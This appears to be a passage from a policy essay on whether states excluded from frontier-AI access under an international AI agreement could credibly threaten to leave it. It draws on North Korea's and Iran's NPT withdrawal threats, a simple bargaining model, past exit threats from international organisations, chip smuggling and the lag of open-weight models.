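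Unlike the 1993 notice, the 2003 notice was hardly a threat, because it left other states no time to make an offer and the inspectors had already gone. It may have served mainly to remove a legal obstacle to what North Korea had begun to do.

The treaty's members have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and there are at least three views of it:

- North Korea left on 11 January 2003, because a suspended notice can resume where it stopped.
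- It left on 10 April 2003, because the suspension had cancelled the earlier notice and a new one needed the full three months.
- It never left, because its reasons did not meet the treaty's conditions or because a state cannot escape a breach by withdrawing.

When the parties met in Geneva in the spring of 2003, the chairman avoided a debate over whether North Korea was still a member by keeping its nameplate himself. Later meetings have also left the question open. Most governments had reasons to prefer this. Accepting the withdrawal would confirm that a state could break the rules and then leave, while rejecting it would mean counting a state with nuclear weapons among the members that had promised never to have them.

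An AI agreement could hardly leave such a question open. Inspectors would need to know whether they still had the right to enter a country's data centres, and suppliers would need to know whether they still had to provide that country with a model.

### What leaving cost

The Security Council discussed the withdrawal in April 2003 and took no action. It imposed sanctions three and a half years later, after North Korea tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Resolution 1718, adopted five days after the test, banned trade in heavy weapons, nuclear and missile technology and luxury goods, and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal from the NPT.

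North Korea has tested five more devices since then, the last in September 2017. By the end of that year the Council had banned its exports of coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles, and capped its imports of refined oil products at 500,000 barrels a year. The fuel oil promised in 1994 came to roughly six times that amount. The sanctions have become harder to enforce since March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them.

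The Council therefore punished North Korea for its bombs and missiles much more than for leaving the treaty. A state that left an AI agreement and built nothing dangerous might also escape heavy sanctions, at least if it had an ally with a veto, as North Korea had in China. But the incumbents would then have less reason to worry about its departure.

North Korea continued to receive offers after it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, it promised to give up its weapons and return to the treaty, and the others agreed to discuss a light-water reactor "at an appropriate time". After North Korea's first nuclear test, the other countries offered it up to a million tons of fuel oil, or other aid of the same value, to disable its nuclear plants. North Korea was outside the treaty, at least by its own account,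 when it received this larger offer, so its bargaining power by then came mainly from its plutonium. The talks collapsed in 2009.

### How far the North Korean case applies to withheld access

In 1993 North Korea was trying to avoid its obligation to let inspectors look for hidden plutonium, and only later sought the reactors in return for its cooperation. An excluded state in an AI agreement would instead complain that it had kept its promises and the incumbents had not.

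North Korea's case is therefore a poor guide to how other governments would treat an aggrieved state. Few governments sympathised with North Korea because it appeared to be trying to get away with cheating. A country that had passed every inspection and still not received its AI model would have a stronger moral claim, and other excluded states would have an interest in supporting it.

The case is more useful for understanding how incumbents weigh a threat to leave. American officials had to compare the cost of an offer with the damage a departure would do, and that comparison would be much the same whatever the departing state's grievance was. The years after 1994 also show how easily a promise made to stop a state from leaving can fall behind schedule. Once the threat had receded, the politicians who had to pay for the reactors had other priorities.

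### Iran's grievance and its threats

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970 and complains that membership did not protect it. Israel attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, including some under IAEA inspection, and the United States joined in nine days later. Within days, members of parliament were preparing a bill to leave the treaty, but parliament instead passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Members revived the idea of leaving in late August, when Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the UN sanctions lifted under a 2015 nuclear deal. The sanctions returned in September, and Iran stayed in the treaty.

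The United States and Israel began a larger campaign of air strikes on 28 February 2026. Fighting has since died down without a settlement, and Iranian officials have repeatedly raised leaving the NPT. The most prominent is Mohsen Rezaei, now secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, Iran's main security body. According to AGSI's *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, he argued on state television on 21 August that membership of the NPT and the IAEA does nothing to prevent an American attack. Esmail Baghaei, the foreign ministry's spokesman, made a similar complaint on 4 October, describing Iran as a fully compliant party that had suffered military attack and the assassination of its scientists, according to اسپوتنیک ایران's *بقائی* (2026).

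The NPT does not promise its members protection from attack, so this is not a case of withheld access either. An older Iranian grievance comes closer. Iran claims a right to enrich uranium under the treaty's promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and the United States has long disputed that claim. AGSI, a research institute in Washington, quotes a passage from a new book by the former Iranian diplomat Hossein Mousavian about a meeting in 2019, the year after President Trump abandoned the 2015 deal. The passage includes a proposal that Iran suspend its NPT commitments and open direct talks with Trump at the same time. The plan would have used the treaty much as North Korea did in 1993. Ali Alfoneh, the institute's analyst, thinks the book suggests that Iran's interest in leaving may be more than a negotiating tactic.

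Rezaei's conditions for leaving the NPT have varied over the year. Before June he spoke of leaving if the United States invaded the Persian Gulf or committed aggression in the Strait of Hormuz. On 19 September he told reporters that Iran had made no decision but could reconsider its membership if American and Israeli actions continued (Sputnik's *Iran Says US and Israel Could Push Tehran Towards NPT Exit* (2026)). By 1 November the condition was a resumption of hostilities (Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026)).

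The latest version of the threat is the clearest, since everyone would know if the bombing had started again. It is also meant to stop an enemy from acting, whereas excluded states would have to make an incumbent deliver a model, and threats meant to force an action are usually harder to use. The incumbent can always say that delivery is coming soon, so there may be no single day on which the excluded states have to act or back down.

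### The bills in parliament

On 20 September 2026 a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted a bill to leave the NPT under parliament's most urgent procedure. He argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm. About a week later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, confirmed that a bill was ready and that members would have to consider it on the day it reached the floor. Parliament was first studying the bill's international consequences, according to Зеркало.az's *В парламенте Ирана подготовили законопроект о выходе из ДНЯО* (2026).

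Parliament was still waiting two months later. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs its committee on national security and foreign policy, told the Iranian agency Fars that members had registered several withdrawal bills and could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. РИА Новости reported his remarks on 23 November in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Calls for Iran to reconsider its membership had meanwhile spread beyond parliament, including to the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, according to *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026) from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

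The government has been more cautious. In October, Baghaei said Iran was a member "for now" and knew its obligations. On 2 November, the day after Rezaei's latest warning, Baghaei told a press conference that Iran still adhered to the treaty (Парламентская газета's *В Иране заявили о соблюдении договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* (2026)). The difference between the government's position and parliament's may be deliberate, because a government can point to an angry parliament while keeping its own options open. When a reporter asked whether the ministry meant to use the bill as leverage against the IAEA, Baghaei replied that the debate was very serious.

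Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who serves on the committee with Azizi, gave the frankest account of why Iran has not left the NPT. فيتو's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports that he said in September that senior officials had ruled it out. He thought leaving would make sense only once Iran had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating it in parliament could do Iran further harm and distance China and Russia from it. Iran's threat to leave is less frightening when a member of the relevant committee publicly explains why the country won't do it.

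### Why Russia and China want Iran to stay

Ardestani was right to worry about Russia. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on 29 September that Russia did not want Iran to leave the treaty and counted on it remaining a party (Reuters, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Russia opposes Iran leaving nuclear non-proliferation treaty, Kremlin says*). Andrei Belousov, who led Russia's delegation at the NPT's review conference in the spring, had already warned that Iran would hurt itself by leaving, since it could no longer rely on the treaty for its peaceful nuclear programme (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *俄外交部：伊朗若退出《不扩散核武器条约》会对其不利*, 2026). Russia built Iran's only nuclear power station, at Bushehr, and supplies its fuel. There is less evidence on China, but Мельникова (2026) reports in *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему* that it does not support a withdrawal either.

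Iran needs the support of Russia and China at the Security Council. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Council for breaching its inspection agreement. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considers Council action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it. If Iran left the treaty, it would risk alienating the two governments that protect it from further UN penalties.

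Russia and China are also nuclear-weapon states under the NPT. They oppose the United States on most questions about Iran, but they share its interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. Excluded states in an AI agreement could likewise find that rivals of the United States don't want them to withdraw. If China were allowed to build frontier systems, it might offer excluded states cheap models to win their support and still want them to remain under the agreement's limits.

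### What Iran has gained so far

Iran's threats have brought it few visible gains. They did not stop the return of UN sanctions in 2025 or the IAEA board's vote in September 2026, and talks with the United States were still stalled after that vote. The risk of another full-scale attack seemed to have fallen by mid-November, but Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) attributed this to the result of the American midterm elections. The threats may have made Washington more careful in private, though there is no public sign of it.

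One reason may be that Iran has already withdrawn much of what other states valued in its membership. According to the Arms Control Association, it has refused to let inspectors into the bombed sites or to update its reports on nuclear material. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA calls safe access to those sites "materially impossible" after the strikes. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told reporters on 18 November that its inspections covered only Bushehr, and that he did not think leaving the treaty would be wise (Haberler's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, İran'da NPT'den çekilme çağrılarını akıllıca bulmadı* (2026)). A formal exit would remove the legal basis for demanding more, but in practice inspectors would lose little of what they have now.

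Excluded states might be tempted to copy this half-exit by staying in an AI agreement, keeping their claim to future access, and refusing inspectors until they received a model. But they would then be in breach themselves, as the IAEA's board judges Iran to be, and the incumbents would have a defensible reason to withhold access.

### What the two cases have in common

North Korea and Iran each acted alone, and each had material for a bomb. North Korea had spent fuel, and Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the attacks began in June 2025. Inspectors have not been able to verify what became of Iran's uranium. Other governments took the threats seriously because they could imagine either country building a bomb after leaving. Both countries also faced heavy sanctions and isolation, and Iran faced war, but most of this resulted from their nuclear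 programmes and would have happened without any threat to leave.

Few excluded states in an AI agreement would be in this position. A middle-sized country that had kept to its limits could not produce a frontier system within a few months of leaving, because it would need chips that the United States and its allies largely control. An incumbent would therefore lose little by letting it go. The few states with large data centres or a strong AI company of their own could do more, but incumbents would also have the most reason to offer them access separately.

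An excluded state that cannot build the forbidden systems would avoid most of the punishment that North Korea and Iran have suffered, since nobody is likely to bomb it for leaving an agreement. It could leave at less risk than either of them, but it would need another way to make its departure matter, most obviously by leaving with other states.

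## When one state's threat to leave is believed

Each government decides for itself whether to leave, even when several threaten to leave together, so a joint threat depends on how credible each member's threat is. A state's threat is credible if the state would be better off leaving once the incumbents had refused its demand. A just grievance does not make the threat credible, because a government that would be worse off outside has reason to stay however badly the incumbents have treated it, and the incumbents can often see this.

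### What life outside has to be worth

A simple model helps to show when leaving pays. It is illustrative, and its units are arbitrary. An excluded state is waiting for access, and its choice depends on six numbers:

- s is what a year of membership is worth to the state without access.
- a is what access would add each year once it arrived.
- q is the probability that access arrives at the start of any given year.
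- o is what a year outside the agreement is worth.
- c is the one-off cost of leaving.
- d is the discount factor, or how much a benefit next year is worth compared with the same benefit now.

If access never came, staying would be worth s + ds + d²s and so on, which adds up to s/(1 − d). The hope of access is worth an additional amount, H. With probability q, access arrives at once and is worth a/(1 − d). Otherwise the state is in the same position a year later, which is worth dH today. So:

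H = qa/(1 − d) + (1 − q)dH

Solving this gives H = qa/[(1 − d)(1 − d(1 − q))]. Leaving is worth o/(1 − d) − c, and the threat is credible if that is more than s/(1 − d) + H. Multiplying everything by (1 − d) turns the comparison into yearly amounts:

o − s > (1 − d)c + qa/(1 − d(1 − q))

The left side is how much better a year outside is for the state than a year of waiting inside. The right side is what the state loses by leaving, spread over the years, plus the yearly value of the chance that it will still get access.

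Suppose d is 0.9, s is 10, a is 8 and c is 20. The cost of leaving is then 2 a year. If q is 0.1, the hope of access is worth about 4.2 a year, so the state gains by leaving only if life outside is worth more than about 16.2 a year. If q is 0, that threshold falls to 12.

| Yearly chance that access arrives | Outside value needed if leaving costs 20 | Outside value needed if leaving costs 5 |
|---|---|---|
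| 0% | 12.0 | 10.5 |
| 2% | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| 5% | 14.8 | 13.3 |
| 10% | 16.2 | 14.7 |
| 20% | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| 50% | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| 100% | 20.0 | 18.5 |

Small signs of progress weaken a threat surprisingly fast. Raising the yearly chance of delivery from zero to 10% weakens it more than raising the chance from 10% to certainty. An incumbent facing a country whose outside option is worth 14 could therefore remove the threat with a small step, for example by opening a pilot project, publishing a new timetable or shipping a small part of the promised computing power. A flat refusal would strengthen the threat, because the country would have nothing to wait for. This gives incumbents a reason to keep postponing access even when they have privately decided against granting it.

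Each postponement makes the supplier's promise to deliver a model less convincing. Suppose the country at first thinks its supplier is equally likely to be sincere or stalling. A sincere supplier has a 30% chance of delivering each year, and a stalling one never delivers. The country therefore starts by putting the chance of delivery in the coming year at 15%. After two years without a model, its estimate falls to about 10%, and after five years to about 4%.

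Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission fits this pattern. The commission adopted a moratorium on whaling in 1982, and Japan stayed for decades while trying to change the policy. According to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026), Japan left over the moratorium in 2018 only after many failed attempts at negotiation. It also lost fairly little by leaving, since it kept observer status and its scientific ties with the commission.

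An excluded state in an AI agreement may not be able to wait that long. Its threat becomes more credible as it loses hope, but its engineers are leaving meanwhile, which lowers o and gives the incumbents less to fear. By the time everyone believes the threat, the country may have little reason to carry it out. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that states are more likely to withdraw when their power is declining, because they expect to bargain from a weaker position later. A country falling behind in AI would have the same motive to act early, while its threat is still hard to believe.

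Impatience makes only a modest difference. A government facing an election might have a d of 0.7. It would value a distant model less, but the immediate loss from leaving would matter more, and with q at 0.1 the outside value it needs rises from 16.2 to about 18.2.

Leaving an international organisation can damage a country's reputation. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that after a country leaves, firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade it and other countries are less likely to sign treaties with it. The coups and wars that came before many exits may explain some of this. Harm that continues for years belongs in o, where it weakens a threat more than a one-time harm would.

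A generous withdrawal clause reduces what a state loses by leaving, but in this example it makes the threat to leave only modestly easier to believe. Cutting the loss from 20 to 5 lowers the outside value needed for a believable threat by 1.5, whereas raising the expected chance of delivery from zero to 10% increases it by 4.2. A supplier's vague assurances could therefore undermine excluded states' threats even if those states had negotiated an easy exit.

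The model leaves out the possibility that a state will rejoin. About half of the states that withdraw from an organisation eventually return to it, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. A government that expects to rejoin has less to lose by leaving. But if it expects news soon about whether access is coming, it may prefer to wait a few months even when the condition above favours leaving.

### Why the incumbents must expect to gain by giving in

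A credible threat can still fail. The incumbents gain by providing access only if p × L, the chance of a departure times the loss it would cause them, is greater than K, the harm they would suffer from the security risks and lost advantage that access brings. If K is greater than L, they will refuse access even when they are certain the state will leave.

K may be much larger than the cost of serving one country, because other excluded states hold the same promise and will notice if a threat gets one of them served first. An incumbent that expects twenty more such demands may refuse one it could easily meet. The state is also worse off when there are several incumbents. If the United States and China both benefit from its membership, each may wait for the other to supply the model.

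When governments were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department thought that small states' right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on how the large members used their votes. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans quote him in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* to support their view that exit clauses protect the weak. But the fund's founders needed small countries to join if it was to stabilise the world's finances, and the right to withdraw restrains large members less when they would hardly miss the country that leaves.

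The incumbents also need to believe that the state will stay once it has what it wants. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that successful coercion requires a credible assurance of restraint as well as a credible threat. In the example, a state with access would still gain by leaving if life outside were worth more than 20, so giving it access would achieve nothing. With q at 0.1, the outside option therefore has to be worth between about 16.2 and 20 for the threat to work, because below that range the state has no reason to leave.

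The form of access affects this assurance. Model weights that a country could keep after leaving would improve its outside option, whereas a hosted service would not. A state that asks for hosted access therefore makes its promise to stay easier to believe, but it also becomes more dependent on the supplier.

### Making a threat firmer

Incumbents cannot observe how well a state expects to do outside, and a government with a poor outside option has every reason to talk as if it had a good one. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguished between two ways leaders can make their intentions believable, tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands when they arrange to suffer politically only if they fail to follow through, for instance by making a promise that voters will remember. They sink costs when they do something expensive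 in advance, such as mobilising troops.

A government ties its hands if it would lose public support by threatening to leave and then staying. If that loss is b, the term (1 − d)c in the condition becomes (1 − d)(c − b). With an outside option worth 13 and q at 0.1, the threat becomes credible only if b is more than about 32. That is over three years' worth of ordinary membership, so minor embarrassment would not be enough. If the incumbents refuse anyway, the government has to choose between a severe loss of public support and an exit that makes the country worse off.

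A purely sunk cost does not change the condition. It persuades others only because a government with no intention of leaving would probably not have spent the money. Most real preparations also make the condition easier to meet. A country that signs a contract with a rival supplier improves its outside option, and one that settles its legal and commercial affairs in advance has less to pay when it leaves. If it has already paid half of the exit cost of 20, the outside value it needs falls from 16.2 to 15.2.

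In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, because a leader who would back down would lose too much by sending one. Fearon also found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this raises the risk of war. The equivalent risk in an AI agreement is that a state leaves when neither side wanted it to.

A state could commit itself to leaving by passing a domestic law that requires withdrawal if access has not arrived by a given date. The law is unlikely to have much effect unless it removes the government's discretion. Iran's withdrawal bills have not done this, since members of parliament are waiting for the leadership's permission to pass them. But under a strict law, if the supplier delivers 80% of the promised computing power two weeks before the date, the government may want to stay and first have to win a vote in an angry parliament. If the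 law is loosely worded, the supplier can send something small and argue that it has met the condition.

A public deadline is easier to set but also easier to ignore. The incumbents can respond with a partial offer, leaving the government to explain why it is walking out just as progress has begun. If the government then lets the date pass, its next deadline will be less credible. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas warn that states which threaten too often get a reputation for "crying wolf". Publicity can also make it harder for the incumbents to give in, because their own voters may see a concession as surrender.

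Filing notice of withdrawal goes further, because the state will then leave unless it stops the process. Most international organisations have a waiting period of six months to a year, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who advise the remaining members to use that time for negotiation. The state can still revoke its notice during that period, which makes filing safer but also less convincing. Filing may still do damage, because investors may assume that the country is leaving, and a supplier that expects the same may stop work on its data centre. A notice meant to speed up delivery could therefore make delivery less likely.

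There is some direct evidence that politicians notice costly signals. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament. Both tying hands and sinking costs affected how the politicians judged a leader's resolve, and the public reacted to these signals too. But incumbents consider more than resolve. They may be quite sure that a country will leave and still decide that its membership is worth less than the model it is asking for.

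### What happened to past threats

Governments seem to seldom carry out their threats to leave international organisations. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched news archives and other records for departures from 534 organisations and found 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. They report that, by some calculations, about 90% of withdrawal threats are not carried out. Vabulas put the figure at 80% in an interview published by Khan (2025), *Dr. Felicity Vabulas on her book "Exit from International Organizations"*. Governments therefore carry out either one threat in ten or one in five, a twofold difference.

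States may follow through more often on threats to leave regional organisations. Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 such threats since 1945 and more than 50 exits, in a sample that Tverskoi puts at 73 organisations. If every exit had followed one of those threats, governments would have carried out roughly 40% of the threats. The true share is probably lower, because a state can leave without threatening first. The share also depends on which remarks researchers count as threats, since a broad definition will mostly add ones that were not carried out.

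If incumbents assumed that p was 10%, they would give in only when a departure would harm them more than ten times as much as providing access would. At 40%, they would give in when it would harm them more than two and a half times as much. Neither figure is quite right, because both include governments that stayed after getting what they had asked for. Suppose 30 out of 100 threats win a concession and 10 of the other 70 end in departure. The chance that a state will leave after a refusal is then 10 in 70, or about 14%.

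An abandoned threat may therefore have been a success, a bluff or something else. During President Trump's first term, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union and the World Health Organization (WHO), and it later took back both notices. A simple count of abandoned threats would treat these as the same result, although the United States stayed in the postal union because the other members changed their rules and in the WHO because Joe Biden became president.

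Actual departures are also hard to interpret. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, writing for the political science site Good Authority, report that a wish to negotiate change motivated two-thirds of withdrawals, so many of the states that left would presumably have preferred to win the argument and stay. They add that exit alone rarely leads to deep reform. Many threats to leave come to nothing, which is compatible with Fearon's finding that leaders do not bluff, because his result applies to signals that have consequences for the leader who sends them. A minister can threaten to leave an organisation in a television interview without facing any.

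A threat to withdraw sometimes brings reform before any state leaves. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas published a study of when this happens in 2023. Their 2024 article, *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, cites that study for the finding that change can come while a state is only threatening to leave, and their 2026 brief describes the conditions for success as "quite nuanced". Neither statement gives a success rate that an excluded state could rely on.

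One of their examples is unusually close to withheld access. NATO members agreed in 2014 to spend 2% of their national income on defence, and many were slow to do so. President Trump threatened to leave the alliance in 2018, and the other members then moved faster towards the target. The United States was demanding something its allies had already promised, as excluded states would be. But the others also relied on it to defend them. They had a second reason to spend more after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, so it is hard to say how much the threat added.

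The results were more mixed at the whaling commission in 1959, when several countries threatened to leave over its quotas. The commission adjusted its policies, and Britain and Japan withdrew their threats, but the Netherlands left anyway and came back three years later. A concession that keeps one unhappy member may be too small for another, so incumbents could choose to satisfy only part of a group.

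Panke and colleagues used exploratory case studies to examine what happened after states left regional organisations or threatened to. They found that pressure from a threat influences whether an organisation changes, but that the direction of change also depends on outside events and on how power and preferences are distributed among the members. The organisation often comes out stronger. That is encouraging for the survival of an AI agreement, but less so for the state making the threat, since incumbents could respond by strengthening inspections without fixing the access problem.

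The same researchers studied 123 threats to leave and found that states make them more often when they have fewer ways to influence an organisation, according to Freie Universität Berlin's description of their book (*Publication*, 2025). Most threats to leave an AI agreement would therefore probably come from members whose departure the incumbents could most easily bear. If a few of these members threatened to leave and then stayed, the incumbents might be slow to recognise a serious threat.

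### How the United States won its postal dispute

The clearest success for an exit threat is the American campaign against the Universal Postal Union's rates in 2018 and 2019. The union, which has 192 members, has coordinated international mail since the 1870s. It sets "terminal dues", the fees that national postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. A formula dating from 1969 gave developing countries lower rates, and China still benefited from it after becoming a major exporter. Sending a small parcel to an American address often cost less from China than from another American city. The White House estimated that the arrangement cost the United States up to $500 million a year.

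In August 2018 President Trump issued a memorandum demanding reform. Negotiations failed, and in October the United States gave the one year's notice that the union's constitution required. The US government said it would try to negotiate new agreements during the year and would take back its notice if they solved the problem. The union called an emergency congress in Geneva for September 2019, a few weeks before the notice ran out.

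The congress considered three proposals. The first kept the old system and raised the rates. The second let every country set its own rates immediately, and the third introduced that freedom gradually. Peter Navarro, the White House adviser who led the American delegation, announced beforehand that the United States would accept either of the last two but would leave if the congress chose the first.

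Members voted 78 to 57 against letting every country set its own rates immediately. Program on Negotiation's *Successes & Messes* describes how the union's director-general then relied on a smaller group of 34 countries, including the United States and China, to find terms that both could accept. On 25 September the congress adopted a compromise without a vote. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of foreign letters and small packets a year could set their own rates from July 2020, and other large importers could follow later. The United States withdrew its notice to leave.

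The United States' threat was credible because leaving would have given it much of what it wanted. Outside the union, it could have charged foreign postal services whatever rates it chose. In the terms of the model, o already included a large part of a. Leaving still had considerable drawbacks, since the United States would have had to make separate arrangements with the union's other members, and mail could have gone astray during the Christmas season. But the administration had already announced that it would seek such agreements, and doing nothing would have led to withdrawal.

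The other members also had more to lose by refusing than by agreeing. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, reported that the United States handled about half of the world's mail, so its departure would have disrupted postal services almost everywhere. A senior Chinese postal official expected his country's payments to almost triple under the concession, but thought the overall effect would be small because China would also collect more from others.

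The United States also did not have to rely on other states to carry out the agreement. It had asked for permission to set its own postal rates, and it could do so once the Universal Postal Union's congress agreed. An excluded state that wins a promise of AI access still depends on the incumbents to supply the model and keep it running. North Korea was in a similar position after 1994, when it won a promise of two reactors and then waited years for construction to begin.

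Harvard's Program on Negotiation credits the outcome to a credible threat combined with a willingness to negotiate. That is a reasonable reading, but it rests on a case chosen because it ended well. Even the most powerful country in the world cannot count on this tactic. The Trump administration also gave notice that it was leaving UNESCO and a treaty with Russia on medium-range missiles, and neither notice led to new terms.

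A small excluded state would lack most of the American advantages. Leaving would not be enough to get it a frontier model, although how much it could obtain from other sources would vary greatly by country. The incumbents might hardly notice its absence. Giving it access could also create security risks far more serious than higher postage.

A small state could still copy some of the method. The Americans stated in advance which offers they would accept, so the other side knew how to end the dispute. They also spent months looking for allies, according to The Daily Signal, instead of relying on the notice alone. A small state could do both, and could time its notice to run out shortly before a meeting where the incumbents needed its support. That would make the threat clearer and more awkward to ignore.

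## What a state could do outside an AI agreement

While in an AI agreement, an excluded state would limit its computing clusters, admit inspectors, keep records of its chips and turn away developers who want laxer rules. It would also help the agreement cover the whole world. The incumbents would lose all of this if the state left, but the loss would matter much more to them with some states than with others. What a state could gain outside the agreement would vary just as much.

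### What the incumbents would lose

Most countries have few AI chips for an agreement to limit. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Data centres of all kinds are slightly less concentrated. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts end-of-2026 capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and only about 2 in all of Latin America.

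The damage a state could do with its own clusters also depends on how strict the agreement is. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, would allow no cluster larger than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of AI computing power. Running at half their top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the training limit. A thousand would take about 12 days and cost around $31 million at 2025 prices.

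Many governments could afford that, so under a strict limit even a modest country could break the central rule soon after leaving, if it could buy the chips. But its first forbidden model would be similar to ones that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

A state that keeps developing advanced AI outside the agreement is the greater danger. Scher and colleagues thought that if only the United States and China stopped, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. That developer's country could therefore ruin a freeze by leaving, though most others could not. If the United States and China were still improving their own models, even that country might never catch up, but there would be one more advanced project that nobody was inspecting.

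A state with no AI industry can still do harm by letting chips pass through its ports untracked. Inspectors need to know where chips go after they leave the factory, and smugglers already send restricted chips through third countries. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth only about $13.4 million, but C4ADS thinks the true volume was almost certainly larger.

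Customs records suggest that chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found the gap by comparing the two countries' figures. Nobody could make that comparison if either country stopped keeping or sharing its records. Chips smuggled to China would be less of a worry if China were an incumbent, but the same traders could supply a hidden cluster elsewhere.

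The effect of a withdrawal depends on how many chips it takes out of the system. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes registering chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and fitting the chips with devices that check how their owners use them. It suggests that such a system could still govern the most powerful models if small amounts of computing power stayed outside it, but adds that most policy goals require some assurance that all relevant actors follow the rules. On this view, the incumbents could tolerate losing the records of a country that few chips pass through, but losing a major trading hub would be a serious problem.

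If the incumbents lost the right to inspect data centres, they could still use commercial satellite images to find large ones and roughly estimate their computing capacity. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for a site in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. It uses the images to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment could remove, works out the power supply from that, and combines the result with data on Huawei's chip sales. Its estimate is the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. It is much harder to tell from satellite images whether a data centre's owner is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one.

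A departing state could also invite developers who find the agreement too strict, much as Panama and Liberia register ships whose owners want lighter rules. It would need land, electricity and permissive laws, and the developers could provide the money. Most of their staff could stay in their home countries because, as the researcher Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a company can build a data centre anywhere and use its chips remotely.

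The incumbents could refuse to sell chips to such a host, but they would find it harder to stop researchers from moving there. The draft by Scher and colleagues restricts research on better training methods because such methods let developers build more capable models with the same chips. A host that sheltered this research could weaken the limits everywhere without owning a large cluster, since a method published in one country works in all of them.

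Any state can stop the incumbents from calling the agreement universal by staying out of it or leaving, although one small state's absence would change little in practice. The incumbents value the claim because their own companies will accept limits more readily if no foreign competitor is free of them, and because other governments are more likely to join in punishing a cheat. Some states also have more influence than their size suggests. Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown summit, so its departure could embarrass the incumbents more than the departure of a richer country that had never taken an interest.

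### Open-weight models

Outside an agreement, a state could most easily obtain an open-weight model, which its developer lets anyone download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago the best publicly available closed models had reached the scores of the best open ones. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

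Other measures give similar or somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the average delay at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. A government that wants AI to defend its banks and power grid would therefore lose more by lacking a frontier model than a government that wants help with school lessons. None of these comparisons can include stronger models that developers may have but have not released.

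Even so, a few months is short compared with the years a state might wait for promised access. In August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two earlier Chinese models, could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind most of Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. If companies keep publishing such models, an incumbent that withholds a frontier model delays a state by only a few months.

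The companies behind the best open models might stop publishing them, however. These companies are in China and the United States, the two most likely incumbents, and an agreement to restrict dangerous AI would probably restrict the release of their models too. Existing copies would still work, but they would fall further behind every day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was still the best open model, but the passage of time alone had increased its lag to 93 days. If the last powerful open release came in 2027, a state that left the agreement in 2030 would be relying on a model about three years old.

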